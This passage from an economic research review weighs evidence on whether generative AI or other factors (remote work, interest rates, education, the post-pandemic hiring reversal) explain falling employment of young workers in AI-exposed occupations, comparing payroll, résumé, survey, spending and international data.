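| | Résumés (Lambert and Schindler) | Payroll records (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
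|---|---|---|
| AI exposure alone | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| AI exposure, accounting for remote work | −0.41 | −1.52 |
| Remote work alone | −1.69 | −0.32 |
| Remote work, accounting for AI exposure | −1.42 | +0.59 |

The two analyses can disagree this much because the answer depends on the minority of occupations that rank high on either remote work or AI exposure and lower on the other. Where both are high, as in software, no calculation can separate their effects. Receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are highly exposed to AI but seldom work from home, while lawyers and sales managers can work from home but are less exposed. Beginners lost more ground in jobs like the receptionist's in the payroll records, but in jobs like the lawyer's in the résumés.

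Differences between the résumé and payroll data could produce this. The résumés come mostly from LinkedIn, where office workers are more likely to have a profile than clerks or tellers, a bias Lambert and Schindler try to correct. Payroll records don't depend on people updating a profile, but the ADP sample covers only full-time workers in the United States and overrepresents large firms. The résumé data also cover three more countries, but that is probably not the reason, since Lambert and Schindler found the remote-work effect on hiring in each country separately.

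The two analyses also define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler, like Hosseini and Lichtinger, use the two lowest of Revelio Labs' seven seniority levels, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. If firms renamed a starting job from "junior analyst" to "associate", the résumés would show fewer junior hires while the payroll records would show no change.

The Stanford appendix attributes the opposite results entirely to differences between the samples. That claim is too strong, and a note in the main text names the definition of "junior" as another possible reason. Researchers could settle the question by running the same analysis with each definition on data that record both age and job level.

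The junior share of employment in exposed occupations evidently shifts by half a point or more for reasons other than AI. With remote work accounted for, the payroll estimate for AI exposure was already −0.59 in 2018, measured against 2019, before generative AI played any part in hiring. The 2025 estimate of −1.52 is much larger, but the 2022 estimate of −0.64 is about the same size as the 2018 one.

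Remote work explains the age difference better than interest rates do, and its effect doesn't need to reverse when the economy recovers. But remote work spread in 2020, while the junior share of hires fell most clearly after 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring once emergency remote arrangements became permanent. Their data end in 2025, so they can't show whether remote work also explains the latest widening of the age gap. Their study also doesn't rule out a strong effect of AI on jobs, since it covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring.

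The two causes may also be connected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Work that people already do through documents, messages and video calls is probably easier to hand to software.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Some of the trouble in exposed occupations began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. Frank and colleagues, three of whom are affiliated with the same Stanford lab as Brynjolfsson, combined monthly unemployment claims with employment figures to estimate the risk of receiving unemployment benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk is usually 20 to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in others. This advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when many office workers could work from home, then shrank rapidly from early 2022. It disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and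 2025.

The risk in exposed occupations started rising months before ChatGPT's release and leveled off afterwards, whereas we would expect it to keep rising if AI were displacing more and more people. It rose from an unusually low point in early 2022 and ended up close to its pre-pandemic level, so much of the apparent deterioration may be a return to normal.

Frank and colleagues used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to compare college graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022 with those from 2013 to 2020, at the same number of months after graduation. The later classes got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT came out. They also got a smaller share of well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a weak market for graduates as well as a problem specific to AI-exposed work.

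A third part of the study bears on whether AI has made textbook knowledge less valuable. Using millions of course syllabi, the researchers measured how closely graduates' courses matched tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster, and those who entered occupations highly exposed to AI earned slightly more. If AI had made their knowledge less valuable, we would expect slower job searches and lower pay. The differences are small, though, and students who choose these courses may be more employable for other reasons.

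Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog, also finds that job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall behind others before 2022, with no further change in the trend after ChatGPT's release. The gap stopped growing after 2023. In Dallas Fed research on Texas, however, existing firms that were more exposed to AI had cut their advertisements by about 5 to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9% in early 2026.

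The New York Fed researchers also found, as EIG did, that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel. This challenges any explanation in which firms stopped wanting beginners in particular, whether because of AI or remote work. But the result may depend on how researchers identify a junior job. EIG and the New York Fed used advertisements that the supplier, Lightcast, had labelled "junior" or "senior". Lambert and Schindler also used Lightcast advertisements, but they counted the years of experience employers asked for and found that openings for people with three years or less had become a smaller share in the occupations most suited to remote work. Both findings would make sense if employers now ask for four years' experience for jobs that still have "junior" in the title. An advertisement may also never lead to a hire, which is one reason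 to prefer payroll records.

The Stanford data go back to 2018 for some firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure how much of the decline only reversed the pandemic boom. They compared young workers' employment in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. From 2018–19 to mid-2020, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, partly because firms kept hiring for jobs that people could do from home. The most exposed occupations then lost about 30 points by June 2026. The first 13 points, lost by around November 2022, reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took these occupations below their 2018–19 position.

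The timing of the decline and the employment of slightly older workers are the best answer to the claim that the Stanford study mistook the end of a hiring boom for an effect of AI. If exposed occupations were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022. It could still have continued after that, because a company that hired many graduates in 2021 may need few new ones for years. But those graduates would by then be in their late twenties and should have raised employment in the next age band. Instead, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds grew somewhat less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

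In the same figures, the decline does not appear to have sped up when ChatGPT arrived. The fall was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 5.4 points a year, and 17 points over the next 43 months, or about 4.7 points a year. One long-running cause could have produced the whole decline, or the end of the pandemic boom could have caused the decline until about the time the old level returned, and AI the decline after that. Frank and colleagues similarly note that the Stanford gap looks like a widening trend rather than a sudden drop in November 2022.

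Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of this argument. In their February 2026 reply, they reported that the within-firm decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier falls probably had other causes, at least in part. That timing fits AI better as an explanation, since more firms had begun to use it by then. It also means another cause could explain the first year or more of the gap without explaining the rest.

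### Interest rates, education and remote work together

Causes that explain little separately might explain more together, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for several at once. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed quintile fell below that in the least exposed, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Factors held constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
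|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work offered in advertisements | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work and education | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for interest rates, remote work and education together lowers the estimate in the main sample to 8.0 points, which is not statistically significant. Most of the reduction comes from education. Controlling for it alone lowers the estimate to 9.1 points, and adding the other two factors lowers it by about one more point.

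The 8-point estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a 19-point disadvantage for the most exposed quintile to a 3-point advantage. Because that range includes both zero and the original 17.9-point gap, the estimate doesn't establish either that a gap remains after controlling for interest rates, education and remote work or that those three factors explain it.

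Like the estimate that controls for education alone, this one is imprecise because its controls overlap with AI exposure. More months of data won't fix the overlap, because the same occupations will still be exposed to both AI and the other factors. The education control may also still be removing part of AI's effect.

Comparing the most exposed quintile with the least exposed may also understate the difference that remains after controls. With all three controls, employment of young workers grew about 6 points more in quintiles 2 and 3 than in quintile 1, the least exposed. The most exposed quintile trails quintile 1 by 8 points, so it trails quintiles 2 and 3 by about 14. Quintiles 2 and 3 are probably the fairer comparison because they include more occupations that employ graduates. But the study gives no margin of error for the 14-point difference, which could still reflect something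 else that separates office work from other jobs.

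## Whether other data show the same gap

The study measured the employment gap only at firms that used ADP throughout the period, but every explanation so far has treated it as a fact about young workers across the United States. If other data show a gap of the same size, we need an explanation that applies across the economy, but if they show a much smaller one, some of the gap may come from the kinds of firms in the sample.

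### Comparisons inside firms

Within-firm estimates supplied the study's earlier headline figures, but they have turned out to be its most fragile result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the young workers each firm employs in each exposure quintile every month, and fit a model of this form:

log(expected employment) = usual size + firm's month + quintile's trend

"Usual size" accounts for the fact that a bank always employs more accountants than cleaners. "Firm's month" accounts for anything that raises or lowers a firm's employment of young workers as a whole in a given month, such as a hiring freeze. "Quintile's trend" is the result, which measures how much employment in a quintile has changed since November 2022 relative to the least exposed quintile in the same firms. The researchers repeat this for each age band, so the method separates young workers from experienced ones.

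The results are in log points, which are 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio. Suppose a firm's young staff fall from 100 to 96 in the most exposed jobs and grow from 50 to 51 in the least exposed. The ratio of the two changes is 0.96 / 1.02, about 0.94, which is a relative fall of 6.1 log points, or 5.9%. For small changes, log points and percentages are almost the same.

The table compares the first and latest versions' estimates for young workers. An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

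| Version and firms included | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, original filters | −11.7* | −10.5* |
| August 2026, original filters | −5.3 | −12.8* |
| August 2026, minimal filters | −6.8* | −11.3* |

The original filters kept only firms with at least ten young workers in every month and a minimum number in each quintile. With those filters, the estimate for the most exposed quintile has shrunk by more than half and is no longer statistically significant, but the estimate for the second most exposed quintile has held up.

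The newer data run 11 months longer, and the gap across all firms widened during those months, which alone might have made the estimate larger. But the researchers had also improved how they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and filled in many missing titles, and they report that the within-firm estimates were the most sensitive to these changes. The new estimate has a margin of error of roughly nine log points either way, a range that includes both zero and the old estimate. The correction therefore removes much of the evidence for a within-firm decline in the most exposed jobs, though the decline may still be real.

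This matters for the explanations because the two quintiles contain different work. The largest occupations in the second most exposed quintile, counting workers of all ages, include sales managers, marketing managers and production supervisors. Software developers and customer service representatives, the study's best-known examples, are in the most exposed quintile. If AI were the main cause, we would expect the decline to be at least as clear in the most exposed quintile as in the second. But the exposure scores are rough, and the two estimates are too uncertain to be sure which decline is larger.

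The method also leaves out many firms, because even the minimal filters require a firm to have employed young people in every quintile of AI exposure. A software company that contracts out its office cleaning may have nobody in the least exposed jobs, which would exclude it. The estimates therefore mostly describe employers with a wide mix of jobs, and may miss specialized firms where AI has changed work the most.

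### National surveys

The Current Population Survey, the main monthly source on US employment, covers about 60,000 households, too few to track young people in particular occupations. In any month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and estimates for such small groups often change by 20% or more from month to month.

The American Community Survey (ACS) is a better comparison, but the Census Bureau publishes it only once a year, and the August revision had data only through 2024. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. The margin of error is about 3.3 points, so the true gap could be zero. In the ADP sample, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points.

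The ADP sample's restriction to full-time employees isn't the reason. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues limit the survey to civilian full-time employees, the difference shrinks slightly, to 1.9 points. They then break the comparison down by sector. The table gives the percentage-point difference in young employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles, and each sector's share of young workers. An asterisk marks survey estimates that are distinguishable from zero.

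| Sector | Share in survey | Share in ADP | Difference in survey | Difference in ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3* | −23.1 |
| Goods production | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5* | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

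The ADP data closely match a representative government survey in professional, information and financial services, where both show young people losing ground in exposed white-collar jobs. This match is important support for the Stanford study. The survey offers little support outside those services, so the claim that the gap extends well beyond office-based industries depends heavily on the ADP data.

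The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, mainly on the least exposed jobs. Employment of young workers in those jobs grew by about 15% in the ADP sample but fell by about 12% in the survey. The figures for the most exposed jobs are much closer, with growth of 7% in the ADP sample and 13% in the survey. Much of the difference is therefore about whether young people were moving into jobs like cleaning and home health care, rather than what happened to young office workers.

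A rough calculation suggests that ADP's larger number of young workers in white-collar services explains only a little of why it shows a larger gap. The average of ADP's sector differences is about 12.6 points when weighted by ADP's own sector shares and 10.9 when weighted by the survey's.

### How the survey's weights changed

Part of the disagreement may come from the survey's weights. The Census Bureau weights each respondent to represent many people, so that the totals match its population estimates. For 2024, it revised those estimates substantially after improving how it measures international migration. The revision changed the weights most for people who are not the householder, the person in whose name the home is owned or rented. About 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile are not householders, compared with 62% in the most exposed, and the average weight fell more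 for young workers in less exposed jobs.

Among full-time employees, the survey had 4.2% more young respondents in the least exposed jobs in 2024 than in 2022. After weighting, the increase is only 0.1%. In the most exposed jobs, the number fell by 0.1% before weighting and by 1.8% after. Without weights, the difference between the quintiles is 4.2 points instead of 1.9. In education, health and public administration, it drops from +24.5 points to +11.2.

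The Census Bureau advises comparing percentages and averages across these years, rather than totals, where possible. The Stanford study can't easily do that because it measures changes in total employment. Unweighted counts don't solve the problem, because they depend on who happens to answer the survey. Based on these counts, reweighting seems to have hidden a couple of points of the gap, which leaves about nine points of the difference between the two sources.

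### Young workers may have moved to other firms

Young people may also have found similar jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which has very few firms with fewer than ten employees and none founded after January 2021. If a large company in the sample stops hiring junior accountants and a new company hires them instead, the ADP figures show a decline and the survey shows no change. Americans have been applying to start businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic, so young people have many new firms to join.

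Brynjolfsson and colleagues find similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but the sample still includes only ADP's clients. They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI tend to have smaller, more senior teams, which would limit how many beginners these firms hire.

The survey and ADP show a similar gap in professional, information and financial services. The survey's gap should be much smaller there if new technology and consulting firms had taken on the missing juniors. Moves into public employment are a more plausible explanation. Public administration accounts for only 1.5% of employment in the ADP sample, so a young accountant who joins a city government will usually be missing from it. This could explain why employment of young workers in exposed jobs grew faster in the survey than in ADP across education, health and public administration, but not why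 employment in the least exposed jobs fell in one source and rose in the other.

### Government records of hiring

Government payroll records cover more workers than surveys do and aren't limited to firms that use ADP. Tucker's Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired*, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which link workers to their employers. These records don't include occupations, so the study sorts combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by how exposed their work is to AI.

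After ChatGPT's release, hiring of 22 to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell immediately and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, their employment there fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. Higher exposure is linked to lower employment among young workers in most sectors, so these data support the Stanford result more broadly than the ACS does.

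The 12% isn't directly comparable with Stanford's 19%. Tucker's figures end a year earlier, and exposure by industry is a less precise measure. It counts a young receptionist at a construction company as less exposed and a young cleaner on a bank's payroll as exposed. Misclassifying workers this way should make the measured gap smaller.

To separate young workers from experienced ones, Tucker uses a triple difference, which compares changes over time between more and less exposed industries, then compares that gap between younger and older workers. Suppose young employment falls by 10% in exposed industries and grows by 2% in others, while older employment grows by 1% in exposed industries and 3% in others. The exposure gap is 12 points for young workers and 2 points for older ones, so the triple difference is 10 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes anything that affects all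 ages in an exposed industry equally.

This comparison provides some evidence that trends in young people's employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The study suggests remote work and rising education levels among workers in exposed occupations as possible reasons. But when ChatGPT came out, hiring of young people dropped abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries, both for newly added jobs and to replace people who had left.

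That sudden drop is hard to attribute to AI's capabilities, which were so limited in 2022 that SIEPR's review calls the timing somewhat surprising. Interest rates had also been rising for months. Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring. Managers might have cut hiring in anticipation of AI's effects, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest happened at the firms they studied.

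A study of local industries seems to contradict these results. It compared the same industry across states, as one of its co-authors describes in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. The oil and gas business in Texas, for example, employs more programmers and marketers than the one in Oklahoma, so it is more exposed to AI. The more exposed local industries made substantial gains. Both findings could be right, since an industry can grow while hiring fewer people in their early twenties, who make up only a small part of its staff.

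### States where people use AI most

Another test is whether young workers lost more ground where people use AI more. ADP's data don't identify firms, so researchers can't match firms to records of AI adoption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared states and found that employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most.

We would expect this pattern if AI use were reducing junior employment, but it is only suggestive. States with large technology industries, which probably adopted Claude early, also had more pandemic hiring to reverse. The usage data come from a February 2026 release, so they mostly show where people use AI now, not where they used it when employment among young workers began to fall.

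The 19% also measures only the fall in exposed jobs, not the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, and a larger fall does not necessarily mean a larger gap. In the study's regional figures, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell much more in the West than in the Northeast, but the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was about 26 points in both regions.

### Firms that spend money on AI

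Firms' spending records measure AI adoption more directly. Ramp, which provides business credit cards and bill payment, can see which of its clients buy AI services. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links these payments to Revelio Labs' workforce records for 21,559 US firms. The data run from January 2021 to February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

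Kharazian and colleagues found that firms that spent heavily on AI had about 10% more employees two years after adopting it, and 12% more entry-level employees. Firms that spent little showed no statistically significant change. Entry-level jobs at the heavy spenders grew slightly faster than total employment, so these firms did not shift toward experienced people. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the reverse at firms that advertised for AI integrators.

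The result seriously challenges the idea that AI adoption generally reduces junior hiring. But a firm with growing sales can afford both AI and new staff, so some of these firms might have grown just as fast without AI. SIEPR notes that Ramp's clients are not representative of US businesses and lean toward technology. Even if AI did help them grow, they may have taken customers from competitors that then hired fewer people.

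Even the heavy spenders in this study did not spend much. According to PYMNTS, they averaged $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, a rate of about $400 a year, while the light spenders averaged $2.78 per month. At that level, many firms may have been buying assistants for their staff rather than systems that do a junior's whole job. Advertising for someone to build AI into the firm's work suggests a larger change, which might explain part of the difference from Hosseini and Lichtinger's results. Researchers could test this by tracking junior hiring at firms that both spent heavily and placed such ads.

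Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* criticizes earlier research for relying on "guesses, surveys, AI exposure scores, and self-interested punditry." Spending records show who bought AI better than exposure scores do, but they can't show what a firm used it for, or whether an employee was using a free chatbot before the firm paid for anything.

### Denmark and Britain

The best evidence from another country comes from Denmark, where researchers can link AI surveys to government records of work and earnings. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and that workers reported being more productive. They then compared changes among workplaces and workers that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that had not.

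Two years after ChatGPT's release, adoption had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Employers did add new tasks, such as overseeing AI and integrating it into their processes. Some adopters moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs and for workplaces that had invested substantially in AI. This makes Denmark a difficult case for AI-based explanations, because young people there also lost ground in exposed occupations, but employers' encouragement of AI did not account for it. Something else may have caused the pattern in Denmark and might have contributed to it in the United States.

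The Danish results, however, are limited evidence about 2026. They describe effects two years after ChatGPT's release, in late 2024, and the within-firm decline in the Stanford data became statistically significant only that year. The study also concerns chatbots, whereas many firms now use agents. A study that follows workers who already have jobs will miss graduates whom nobody hired. The workplace comparison is more useful for detecting this, although employers might have cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI's effects, whether or not they had introduced chatbots.

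British evidence is closer to the Stanford result. SIEPR lists a December 2025 study of the United Kingdom by Bouke Klein Teeselink among the studies that found negative effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI. That suggests the age difference is not limited to American payroll data. But British firms also faced the aftermath of the pandemic, so finding the pattern in a second country doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

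### Who is starting new jobs

More recent data suggest that new hires may be getting older in general, not just in AI-exposed jobs. Revelio Labs (2026), in an analysis last updated at the end of October, found that the average age of people starting new positions has risen sharply since 2022. Almost all of the increase occurred within occupations. Revelio attributes it to delayed retirement as well as weaker entry-level hiring, and finds that aging is fastest in jobs that involve a lot of contact with people.

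The analysis separates workers by age but does not divide occupations by AI exposure. Jobs that involve contact with people include customer service, which is highly exposed, and home health care, which is not. If the average age of new hires were rising just as quickly in home health care, AI would be a poor explanation for the change. The average could also rise without a drop in young hires if older people were returning to work. The ADP data suggest that more and less exposed jobs do differ, because employment of young workers grew in the less exposed ones.

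All these comparisons start with people who have jobs, so they show little about where the missing young workers went. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, instead measure exposure for each college major. They combine the exposure scores of the occupations that a major's graduates usually entered before generative AI spread, then examine how the occupations that graduates enter have changed since. A computer science graduate who becomes a sales representative still counts as having an exposed major, so this method can detect moves into other work that would look like lost jobs in a study of software developers.
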